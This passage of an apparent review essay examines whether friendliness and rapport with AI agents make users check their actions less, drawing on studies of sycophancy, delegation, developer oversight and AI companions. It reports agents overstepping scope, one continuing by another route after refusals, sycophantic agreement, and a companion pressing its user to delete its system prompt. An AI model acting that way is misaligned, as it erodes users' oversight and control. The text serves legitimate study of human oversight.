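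A personal agent such as Ana's would be friendly and often refer to her life, so the warm, tailored assistant is the closest comparison. That assistant did about as well as the plain one. The resemblance is limited, though, because the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the participant's background, which a friend who already knows your background doesn't usually do.

Yazan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two explanations: emojis made the warm assistant seem less competent, or its praise looked like an attempt to win people over. The second could help explain why warmth had different effects in the two experiments. The budget assistant was trying to change people's minds, whereas the quiz chatbot had no reason to win them over. An agent asking for approval is somewhere in between, because it has done some work for the user but also needs their permission.

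### Flattery and agreement

A friendly agent may also agree with its user too readily. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans chatted about self-driving cars with an agent that was either complimentary or neutral. The agent began with a balanced overview. After participants gave their opinion, it either shifted to their view or kept presenting both sides.

People found the complimentary agent less authentic when it shifted to agree with them (3.55 out of 7) than when it stayed balanced (4.03). They found the neutral agent more authentic when it shifted to agree (4.09) than when it stayed balanced (3.71). Participants who found the agent more authentic also tended to trust it more. Some who talked to the complimentary agent that agreed with them complained that it was a "yes man". One who talked to the neutral agent that agreed thought it had done so because "I was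 making good points", although it was instructed to agree with everyone.

Participants in Sun and Wang's experiment rated the complimentary agent 4.97 for being complimentary and friendly and the neutral one 4.81, so they barely noticed the difference in manner that was supposed to produce these effects. The neutral agent was also more formal, which could have mattered as much as the lack of praise. Sun and Wang measured trust only with questionnaires, so it is unclear whether the agent's manner would have changed how much anyone checked its claims.

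If the pattern is real, though, quiet agreement would be a greater danger than flattery, because people can see flattery and allow for it. Ana might be suspicious of an agent that called her travel plans brilliant but not of one that simply agreed with them. If a company removed the compliments but left the agreement, users could trust the agent more despite having less reason to.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence on how people use agreeable advice. In the study, 1,500 people made choices across 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary AI, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to no AI.

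The ordinary AI flattered people and gave them 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. People with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't talked to an AI, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the AI to push them further apart. A more sycophantic version reduced this effect but didn't leave people further apart than they would have been without AI. Participants found that version less useful and enjoyed it less.

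Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some sycophancy and discount it, while still learning from the rest of what the AI tells them. If people treat warmth the same way, a familiar level of friendliness might have little effect on approvals, but a sudden increase after an update could affect them before users learn to discount it.

That comparison is limited. Participants in these tasks got arguments and facts, including some that went against their leaning, and the AI made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. An approval prompt may show only the action the agent has chosen, so a user who discounts the agent's enthusiasm may have little else to judge the action by.

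Other experiments have found that sycophancy can do harm. Conlon and Schwardmann describe one by Cheng, Lee and others in which people consulted an AI about a conflict. Those who used a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than those who used one designed to avoid sycophancy. The study had no group without AI. Rathje and others found that standard models didn't affect attitudes to four divisive political issues, but that models prompted to be especially sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

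### People who liked one voice and followed another

People can even like an assistant more and follow its suggestions less. *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (Scott-Sharoni, 2025) describes four studies comparing a humanlike voice agent with a robotic one. In the first, people answered trivia questions, learned the agent's answer and could then change their own. Those who found the agent more humanlike liked it more but changed their answers less often. In the second, people made moral judgments, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them, and they followed the humanlike agent less than the robotic one.

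Scott-Sharoni explains this partly by automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. A robotic agent benefits from this assumption, while a humanlike one has to earn trust as a person would. The third study, which fits this idea, had participants play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants punished the humanlike agent for not cooperating, even when this lowered their own score, but didn't punish the robotic one this way.

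This is some evidence against the idea that refusing a friendly agent feels rude. People might be more willing to refuse a friendly agent that has let them down, because they judge it as they would a person. But the agent in the game had openly failed to cooperate. A friendly agent that books the wrong train may not provoke the same response, especially if the user hasn't noticed the mistake.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) summarizes the studies as showing that people prefer a personable AI but are more likely to obey a robotic one. Scott-Sharoni more cautiously reports that in the fourth study, a simulation of a self-driving car, compliance depended on the agent, its driving style and the situation. The article also treats obedience as a good thing, as it would be with a robotic guide dog, but it can be a problem when users have to approve an agent's actions.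 If people defer more to a robotic-sounding AI, they might approve a bad purchase more readily when the prompt is dry and official-looking than when it is chatty.

An earlier quiz experiment by Donna Schreuter gave a different result. People changed their answers more often to match an assistant with a human voice than one that communicated in text. But there was no significant difference between the human voice and a robotic one, so having a voice may have mattered more than sounding human.

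A humanlike manner can also increase influence, as the hypothesis about trust would predict. In two experiments with 2,065 people, Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2026) found that humanlike chatbots strengthened conservative women's belief in a sexist stereotype, and that this effect was linked to how human and trustworthy the chatbots seemed. The result concerns one group and one belief, but it shows that the effect of a humanlike manner can depend on who the user is and what they already think.

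### Why the experiments might disagree

The effects may be weak because the neutral chatbots were already friendly. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separated warmth from competence more fully than the other experiments did. In that study, 58 people, mostly students, talked to nine versions of a chatbot, combining three levels of warmth with three of competence, and rated each version.

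Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.6 points for warmth. Almost all of the gain from warmth came between the lowest level and the middle one. Making a cold chatbot pleasant may therefore increase trust, while making it even warmer may add little. In both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated the neutral chatbot above the midpoint for warmth, so it may already have been warm enough that the emojis had little further effect.

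Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth had a small effect on trust, with no sign that the effect depended on competence. A chatbot that was bad at its job gained about as much trust from being friendly as a good one did. Warmth also raised ratings of competence slightly, by 0.4 points. This supports the idea that liking an agent makes its errors seem less likely, but Kirk and colleagues found that a friendly manner had no effect on how helpful people rated their model. The difference may come from the method, since participants who try nine versions in one session can compare them directly, which makes small differences stand out. Most users only ever see one version of an agent.

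Emojis and praise also fall far short of rapport. In both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated whether the answers seemed warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic. Those ratings describe the messages, not how close participants felt to the chatbot, and participants had no reason to feel that it knew them. When Ana's agent remembers her father's operation and asks how it went, it may affect her in a way that "Amazing question!" could not. These experiments therefore test whether warmth changes behavior directly, and mostly don't test whether rapport increases trust.

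The experiments were also short. The chat about self-driving cars lasted about six minutes on average, and half of the participants in the budget experiment finished within about twelve. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people's feelings about the model changed over four weeks, but sessions this short can't show whether users' checking would change too.

It may also matter whether people decide before or after they hear from the AI. Scott-Sharoni's trivia players and the participants in the budget experiment had already decided, so following the AI meant changing their minds, and friendliness didn't make them more likely to do that. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot answered first, and warmth seemed to make people a little more likely to accept its answer. Approval prompts are more like the quiz, because the agent proposes an action and the user, who often hasn't thought about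 the details, can agree without giving up an opinion. This explanation is speculative, since the AI answered first in only one of these experiments. Researchers could test it by asking some people which train they would choose before showing them the agent's choice, and asking others afterward.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Scott-Sharoni's participants followed the agent they liked less. In the budget experiment, warmth affected confidence in the experts, at least without tailoring, but didn't detectably change decisions. Participants who considered the assistant honest and unbiased were more likely to follow it, while feeling secure and comfortable relying on it made no significant difference. They answered these questions after deciding, so they may have been justifying their choices. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a comforting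 relationship can replace confidence in an agent's competence.

### Warm models can make more mistakes

Most of these experiments could make warmth look safer than it is, because researchers try to keep the content the same to isolate the effect of style. Yazan and colleagues rewrote the same answers in a warmer tone for the quiz and gave the assistant the same arguments in every version of the budget experiment, so the warm chatbot was as likely to be wrong as the neutral one.

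Real products may not work that way. *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy*, published by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in *Nature* in 2026, found that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Yazan and colleagues note that this can happen even when the warmth consists only of surface cues. A friendly agent isn't necessarily less reliable, since a company could test for this and correct it, but a study that examines only users would not detect the problem.

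A less accurate agent makes each check more valuable, because more of its actions are bad. If users also become more lenient, the two problems multiply. In the invented example of the agent with 20 bad actions in every 1,000, the user approves 40 percent of the bad ones, so 8 get through. If training the agent to be warm raised the number of bad actions to 30, that change alone would let 12 through. If the user also became lenient enough to approve 57 percent of them, about 17 would get through, roughly twice the original number.

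Sycophancy could also make the extra mistakes harder to catch. A wrong date on a ticket contradicts what the user asked for, so a careful check will reveal it. A sycophantic agent might instead buy a ticket that Ana wished for but didn't request, or write an excuse she would like to be true. Those mistakes would be harder for her to notice because they match her hopes.

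## How students and developers decide what to check

The quiz and budget experiments were about a chatbot's answers. Several studies published in 2026 looked at how people supervise AI that does work for them. None varied how friendly the AI was, so they can't show the effect of rapport, but they offer evidence on whether people who trust an agent more, for whatever reason, watch it less.

### An email that nobody previewed

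Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates try OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. In a 45-minute session, each gave it the same five tasks, using made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on questions including how successful it had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

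| Task in the study by Pochampally and colleagues | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
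| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Only the email made students much more cautious. High stakes alone didn't have this effect, since students were relaxed about the submission check even though a mistake could hurt their grade. But in that task the agent only identified a file, and students could look at it before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and also reaches someone else. The email was the only action of that kind, so the study can't separate the effects of the two properties. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected how cautious they were.

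OpenClaw had sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students raised this. Pochampally and colleagues call their reaction "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked permission first. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have stopped for a review. The agent did what that student asked, so this wasn't overreach in the usual sense. The schedule task gave a clearer example of overreach when the agent saved a file without telling the students, which surprised eight of them.

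Pochampally and colleagues argue that the regret was about authority, not poor output. The unanimous complaint about the missing preview is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers had asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, and a student with no regrets could have given the same answer. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so part of the drop in trust may have come from its mediocre quality. But poor quality probably doesn't explain the whole reaction, because students were happy for the agent to go ahead with the schedule, which was the next least successful task.

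Students wanted to be asked about the email much more than about anything else, but they did not want to check its result by hand significantly more than the results of the other tasks. They may have cared more about having the final say than about the checking that goes with it. However, there is little point in checking an email that has already been sent. The version of OpenClaw in the study showed no approval prompt for the email, so we don't know how carefully these students would have read one.

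### What people say they would hand over

A larger survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), asked 289 American adults who had used AI before how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15 percent of cases and none of it in 16 percent.

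People can want an agent to do most of the work and still keep the last step for themselves, which may explain why communication ranked so high even though the email had bothered students so much. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasize this preference, which they call bounded autonomy. But respondents explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8 percent of the written answers. Many may have taken approval for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task. People may also not think much about approval until an agent has acted without it, as OpenClaw had with the students.

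Trust was among the best predictors of what people would delegate. Each additional point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with about three times the odds of wanting more automation. Privacy concerns made no significant difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust and other factors. However, respondents had only read about these agents, and people who say they would keep the final decision may not pay much attention when they make it.

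### Developers' shortcuts

Developers have supervised real agents for longer than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started, by limiting what it could access and agreeing on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the result afterward.

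Developers couldn't read everything the agents wrote, so they used four rules of thumb. They assumed that the agent had done what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked wrong. When working with something unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer, describing how they deferred to an agent about a code library, said, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

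A developer who doesn't know Go will miss many mistakes in it, so checking an agent's Go code is less useful. That makes it more understandable to trust an agent most where you know least, but the developer's ignorance doesn't make the agent any more reliable. It may be reasonable for developers to skip a check they can't do well, but then they need a colleague to do it, or a task where mistakes don't matter. A friendly manner could also have an unusually large influence here, because the user has so little else to go on. That is only a guess, since the interviews were about review methods, not how developers felt toward their agents.

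The same developers were much stricter when the code mattered. One read and approved every line of software that other teams depended on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Salerno, Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern a year later in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

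In the survey, 70 percent said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32 percent said they supervised it less after it had proved reliable. 82 percent were more willing to grant a permission if the agent was working in a controlled environment, 81 percent if its access was clearly limited, and 57 percent if they trusted the tool or its maker. More respondents therefore seem to rely on limiting the damage an agent can do than on trusting it. They could choose several answers, so these figures show how common each consideration was, not how strongly it affected anyone.

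About 62 percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, however much they trusted it, and 59 percent said the same of email and other personal information. Many people who use personal agents like Ana's have already given them this access. The respondents answered as software professionals, who may have more to lose or a better idea of what can go wrong.

Users who are tired or short of time may check less even if their trust in the agent hasn't changed. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". About 42 percent of respondents sometimes skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and a third had become less careful with permission requests over time. So if users check an agent less after a month, they may be busy or bored rather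 than more trusting.

People's reports of how carefully they check are also hard to rely on. In the same survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, and 21 percent approved them by default. Some of the others may have used a sensible shortcut, such as checking only which file the agent wanted to change. Records of what users click would be more informative, and some companies have published approval rates from their products.

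Even when users decide carefully what to permit, they can leave an agent room to overreach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

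Users can also stay busy with an agent without judging its work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), another interview study, describes people who kept prompting and approving while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. One checked a few functions and continued without reading the code. Another had relaxed until the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". An error can only prompt this reaction if the user notices it, and an email that mentions a father's operation to the wrong person may go unnoticed for a long time.

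### Fifteen times the odds

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) gives the largest estimate of how trust affects delegation. The 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, watched seven short videos of everyday activities. After each one, they answered a question about it, such as what the person did after holding a blanket, and then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI. Some of these answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They also said whether they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate the task fully if they needed a similar video summarized.

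When someone's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 7.1 to 31.4). Because this compares each person with themselves, the result can't be explained by some people being both more trusting and less careful in general. For someone who would normally have a 5 percent chance of delegating fully, an extra point of trust would raise that chance to about 44 percent, or to 27 percent at the low end of the interval.

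However, participants only said how they would delegate, and none of them gave the AI a task. They could choose to check the result with one click, without having to do any checking. They also rated their trust just before choosing, so they may have tried to make the two answers consistent.

The figure also covers two steps: from rejecting the AI to using it with checks, and from using it with checks to delegating fully. Only the second is a loss of supervision, but the statistical model was built on the assumption that trust affects both steps equally. Participants usually kept some control even when their trust was high. In 79 percent of the 217 cases where they gave one of the top two trust ratings, they still chose to check the result or reject the AI's help. At the highest rating, nobody rejected the AI's help, and 37 of 64 choices were to check the result.

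Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on. Their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22 percent with each video, but their trust didn't show a similar rise. Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether people were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired. A study that measured only trust would have missed this change, and could miss a similar one in people who use an agent every day.

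### People who trusted the agent and people who relied on it

Observing people at work gives less clear results. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour with a coding agent. Their task, adapted from a real hiring exercise, was to build a model that predicted which employees would leave their jobs. The data didn't include who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct it from the same information it then used to make the predictions, so the model was predicting its own inputs and its high accuracy was meaningless.

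Fifteen participants built a model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed, although four had substantial expertise in data science. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results and more satisfied with the agent, but their work was no better. With only 20 people, a correlation had to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and the quality of the work.

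Ma and colleagues also compared how involved people said they would be with how involved they were. Of the 12 participants with less expertise, seven left more to the agent than they had said they would, and none left less. The experts' predictions were about right on average. Some of the gap may be because participants had been describing their usual work, and this task was new to them. Still, the result suggests that surveys overstate how closely people will supervise an agent, especially when the work is outside their field.

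Trust did not reliably predict how closely individuals supervised the agent. The participant with the least trust, a designer, let the agent make the decisions because they didn't know how to do the task. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to", they said. A data scientist with high trust stayed closely involved because the dataset was unfamiliar. This seems to contradict the developers who trusted agents more in unfamiliar territory, but the data scientist had the skills to investigate new data, while the developer using an unfamiliar library had no similar advantage. How closely people supervise may depend as much on whether they can check the work as on whether they feel a need to.

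People who made more of the decisions themselves understood the work much better but finished less of it. Reading the agent's output was not enough to ensure good work. One participant read most of it aloud and still submitted work that scored 38 percent for validity.

### Where the trust came from

These studies make it likely that trust reduces supervision, but they don't show by how much. The clearest statistical links are between trust and what people said they would do. In the study that observed people working, their reliance was sometimes the opposite of what their trust would suggest. What the agent is doing often seems to matter more than trust. Users may still watch an agent they trust closely when it is about to delete files, and may barely check one they distrust if they are in a hurry.

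That protection only works if the user recognizes that an action is risky. Words like "send" and "delete" are an obvious warning, but users get no such warning when an agent edits a few extra files or buys a ticket they only wished for. If rapport does make people less careful, the effect may therefore be largest for actions that look routine, which would fit Bickmore and Cassell's explanation of their results with REA.

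None of the studies can show whether the trust they measured came from rapport. Nobody asked participants whether they liked the agent or felt that it understood them. Chiatti and colleagues' participants had just seen an answer to a question they had tried themselves, so their trust probably depended mainly on whether the answer looked right. Salerno and colleagues asked about trust based on experience or reputation, which combines an agent's track record with the standing of the company that made it. Ma and colleagues combined trust with comfort in delegating, and Wheeler and colleagues asked about imaginary agents with no track record or personality.

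Other research has also had trouble separating these sources of trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that earlier studies had linked humanlike design to both cognitive and affective trust, the two kinds that Maeda and Quan-Haase distinguished, but had not shown how it affects each one differently. An agent could get the same score on a trust questionnaire by booking ten train tickets correctly or by responding kindly when a user mentions a sick parent.

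*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, comes closest of this work to addressing rapport. The system required users to stop at certain points and check its work. Even so, after using it only briefly, 22 of 63 users gave high ratings for trust in its summaries without further checking. The researchers suggest that the fluency and responsiveness that make an assistant pleasant may also make people feel less need to check. They didn't test this, and finding an assistant pleasant to use is different from liking it.

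In everyday use, rapport and track record tend to grow together. After three months, Ana would have had many friendly conversations with her agent and seen it book many trains. If it had kept making mistakes, she might have stopped using it, so the people who still like their agents after months are mostly people whose agents have worked well. Asking them how they feel about their agents and how carefully they check can't separate the effect of rapport from that of track record. Separating them would require comparing two agents that make the same mistakes but talk differently.

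## People in relationships with agents that can act

Some people call an AI agent their partner and have given it an email account or access to their files. They clearly feel rapport, which the studies of students and developers didn't measure. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions of this kind. Nine called the agent a romantic partner, and one a friend and assistant. The relationships had lasted from three months to two years.

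The companions ran on general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT. The women had added tools, memory files, and timers that woke the agent when nobody had written to it. Nine of the ten had set up their agents to act outside the conversation, for example by editing files or posting online. Six of the women had never programmed before.

The group is small and unusual. Feng and colleagues found the women through their public posts on one social media platform, so they probably left out people who had given up on their agents. They had no comparison group and didn't check the women's accounts against records of what the agents did. The interviews therefore can't show whether closeness makes people check less on average, but they reveal reasons for not checking that a short experiment would probably miss.

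### Letters left unread

A 26-year-old identified as P10 connected her agent to email so that it could write to pen pals. Forwarding the messages by hand would have been easier, but she would have seen them, and she wanted the agent to be able to "keep some things private from me." She considered the letters part of its own life. The setup exhausted her, and the agent used it only a few times, but she didn't regret it. Another woman, P9, let her agent write whatever it liked in its diaries and rarely interfered.

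Leaving an agent's letters unread out of respect is different from believing that the agent is reliable. It also differs somewhat from finding it rude to refuse a request, because P10 set things up so that she wouldn't see the letters at all. She could think her agent writes poor letters and still not read them, just as people who think their partner writes badly usually still leave the partner's letters unopened. A questionnaire about trust could completely miss this reason for not checking.

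The difference also affects what would make someone check more. In the rough calculation of whether a check is worth making, trust lowers the user's estimate of *p*, the probability that the action is bad. Respect raises *c*, the burden of checking, because looking feels intrusive as well as taking time. Showing P10 that agents often make mistakes might change her estimate of *p*, but it wouldn't make reading the letters feel less intrusive.

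The pen pals were real people, though, and P10 might never find out if the agent told one of them where she lived. Feng and colleagues didn't establish whether she later read any of the letters, or whether the agent needed her permission to send them.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this comes from closeness. Developers with no obvious attachment to their agents also leave much of the agents' work unread, usually to save time. But P10 went to extra trouble to avoid looking, which is hard to explain without the relationship.

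In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a similar reluctance among people whose companions mostly talked. They analyzed posts from an online community, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Some had asked their companions to choose their own names out of respect, and one hesitated to control the companion's behavior. Another refused to use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, because it would be like trying to hack the companion. But others gave their companions explicit instructions about how to behave, so closeness doesn't always make people reluctant to take control.

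### Agents that ask for more freedom

P3's agent complained that its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) was too controlling, as if she were writing a manual for it. She deleted much of the prompt at the agent's "strong suggestion" but kept the right to step in if it made errors. She had been discussing autonomy with the agent and had seen how other users set up their companions, so its complaint may partly have repeated her own ideas, as a sycophantic model might.

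The deletion may have done her little harm. Feng and colleagues don't report which instructions she removed, and hers was the only one of the ten agents without listed tools for acting outside the conversation. The same request could matter much more with an agent like Ana's. If Ana deleted a line telling it to ask before sending email, the change would affect every later email, and she might make it while thinking about the agent's feelings rather than her manager's inbox.

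Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied had also let their companions write their own custom instructions, and others had worked on the instructions with the companion. The instructions mostly concerned personality, but these cases show that people may treat an agent's settings as something to negotiate with it.

Some people may defer to their companions even more. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that some potential participants asked their AI partners whether they should take part, and several then declined. Interview studies may therefore miss some of the people who are most influenced by their companions.

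### What they still controlled

The women in the study by Feng and colleagues still set limits on their agents. One participant, P6, let her agent act freely in most ways, but it had to ask for confirmation before ordering takeout. She expected to discuss any change to its code or abilities beforehand, and could review its routine activity afterward. She said she set these limits because of how controllable the technology was, not because of how close she felt to the agent.

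P9, who left the diaries alone, stepped in when her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. She had it delete and revise the post, and afterward it generally consulted her first. She seems to have cared more about where information about her ended up than about reading everything the agent wrote, but she acted only after the post was public.

These cases make it unlikely that closeness simply removes people's caution. They are weaker evidence of how well people check. P6 was the only person reported to have required confirmation before the agent spent money, and we don't know whether she read the orders before approving them.

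Participants sometimes limited what an agent could do because they felt close to it. P10 didn't want her agent to have a camera, even one that kept all its images on her own devices. "I still want to look my best in front of my partner," she explained. She added that she might consider a camera pointed away from her if the agent strongly requested it.

People can also trust a companion while distrusting the company that runs it. Chiu and Foote (2026) found this when they interviewed 15 users of companion apps, mainly Replika, in early 2025. Many users felt safer confiding in the AI than in friends, since it wouldn't gossip or judge them. Their views of the companies ranged from trust to resignation. As precautions, several withheld their full names, photos or government ID numbers, gave fake names, or signed up with a separate email address. Even so, one user said the companion's manner made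 it easy to overshare by mistake.

Those precautions would be much harder to take with an agent that acts. Ana can't buy a train ticket under a fake name if the railway checks identification, and her agent can't write to her manager from an anonymous account. Once it has access to her inbox, it can read things she never chose to tell it. The people in Chiu and Foote's study protected themselves by controlling what they disclosed, so someone with the same habits could lose most of that protection when using an agent, even if they were just as careful.

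Closeness can also weaken such precautions. Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 people, all of whom described becoming more open with their AI partners as the relationship deepened. One said of his partner, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day." Others still tried to stay anonymous. Like Chiu and Foote, though, the researchers asked what people disclosed, and people may be more careful about what an AI does on their behalf than about what they tell it.

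### Understanding the machinery

The interviews suggest that people who build these agents are no less likely to see them as independent. P10 had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, a timer she had set woke the agent, and it searched the school's website. She was deeply moved. She knew the timer had woken it, but felt that what it did next was "something he decided at that moment". P1 said she knew AI wasn't conscious, but that her agent felt more like a being with a soul.

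P10 hadn't asked for the search. It would count as overreach if she had meant the timer only to let the agent write in its diary, but she seems to have given it more freedom than that. Either way, she took the search as a sign that the agent had been paying attention to her. By contrast, when OpenClaw saved a file that the students testing it hadn't requested, eight of them were surprised, and none seems to have found it touching.

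A search does no harm, but the same reaction could make more consequential actions harder to judge. Suppose Ana's agent bought the train ticket because she had said she wished she were with her father. If she saw this as thoughtful, she might not ask herself whether she had wanted to travel that weekend. She might even be reluctant to get a refund.

Many proposed rules for AI companions focus on telling users that they are talking to a machine. Feng and colleagues point out that these women already knew this, and that knowing it didn't weaken their sense of the agent as someone separate from them. Reminders would therefore probably have little effect on people like them.

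But anyone whose feelings faded once they understood how the technology worked would have had less reason to stay in the relationship and appear in the study. Lee and colleagues found that interviewees who knew more about the technology tended to describe their companion's apparent agency as patterns from its training data. One of them, who had built companions for others, thought that understanding language models better could reduce emotional overreliance. So knowledge may change how some people see their agents, even if it didn't for these ten.

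### Limits in code and limits in prompts

If people sometimes choose not to check an agent's actions, it matters what the agent can do unchecked. A developer can limit the agent with an instruction in its prompt, such as "Ask before you email anyone at work." The model will usually comply, but it may stop following the instruction in a long conversation or treat a particular email as an exception. The developer can instead write the limit into the program around the model, so that the program sends no email until the user presses a button, whatever the model outputs.

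Ana couldn't tell the two kinds of limit apart by talking to her agent, since it would ask her before sending in both cases. She might find out which kind she had only when the model failed to follow it.

Feng and colleagues read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects, including OpenClaw. Four were companions, four were assistants, one was designed to be both, and three were components that add features such as memory or timers to other agents. The companions and assistants used many of the same mechanisms. In both, a timer or another event triggers the model, which then decides what to do.

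They differed more in their reasons for contacting the user. The assistants were supposed to have something useful to offer, while a companion called Miru could send a greeting just because the user had been silent for a long time. Feng and colleagues suggest that turning down such a greeting may feel more like rejecting someone than turning off a feature. This is their interpretation of the design, which they didn't test with Miru's users.

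The table compares how six of the projects limit unwanted contact.

| Project inspected by Feng and colleagues | Purpose | Limit on contacting the user | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miru | Companion | Checks whether the user has been active recently | Code |
| N.E.K.O | Companion | Pauses after the user says goodbye | Code |
| dylan-heartbeat | Companion add-on | Sends whatever the model writes unless it explicitly chooses silence | The model's choice |
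| Sentient | Assistant | Holds notifications during quiet hours | Code |
| Leon | Assistant | Makes similar suggestions less often after a refusal | Code, once a model has judged that the user refused |
| GAIA | Assistant | Doesn't repeat offers that the user has declined | Prompt |

The friendlier systems didn't consistently have weaker limits. Miru's prompts encourage it to attach emotional meaning to the user's silence, but its code can block a message. GAIA is more businesslike but relies on the model to follow an instruction. A company could therefore make an agent warm without weakening its limits.

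Limits written in code can also depend on a model's judgment. If a user answers one of Leon's suggestions with "maybe later", a model has to decide whether that was a refusal before the code can act on it. Because Feng and colleagues didn't run any of the systems, they can't say how often models ignored their prompts. Their comparison covers messages to the user, so it doesn't show how these projects would handle a purchase.

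The clearest example of an enforced limit in the interviews came from P1, who made her agent's access read-only after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. That limit works even when she is tired or feeling fond of the agent, because it doesn't depend on her checking anything. P9's agent was supposed to consult her before posting, but that arrangement worked only as long as the agent kept to it. P1 could still restore her agent's access whenever she liked, so even a limit in code depends on the user's willingness to leave it in place.

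### Privacy for the agent, protection for the user

Feng and colleagues don't think users should have to read everything. They propose "protective visibility", which would let users leave an agent's diaries alone but keep two kinds of material open to inspection and correction. The first is what the agent records about the user, including its guesses. The second is anything with effects outside the relationship, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to someone else. P10's letters would fall into the second group, because strangers receive them.

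This division is sensible because it protects other people without requiring users to give up a kind of privacy they value. It would be hard to apply to diaries, though. A companion's diary is likely to be partly about its user, and some systems feed such notes back to the model, which can affect what it does next. A private entry saying that Ana secretly wants to quit her job could influence an email to her manager.

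The proposal also lets users check an agent's actions without ensuring that they do. P10 could have a complete record of the letters and never open it. Even if she opened it, she couldn't take back a letter that had already arrived. Feng and colleagues therefore also recommend controls that apply before the agent acts, including confirmation of individual actions, read-only modes, and refusals that the system stores as fixed rules. Confirmation would still depend on the user reading the request, so a limit on what the agent can access may be more useful for someone who would rather not look.

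### Sympathy after a mistake

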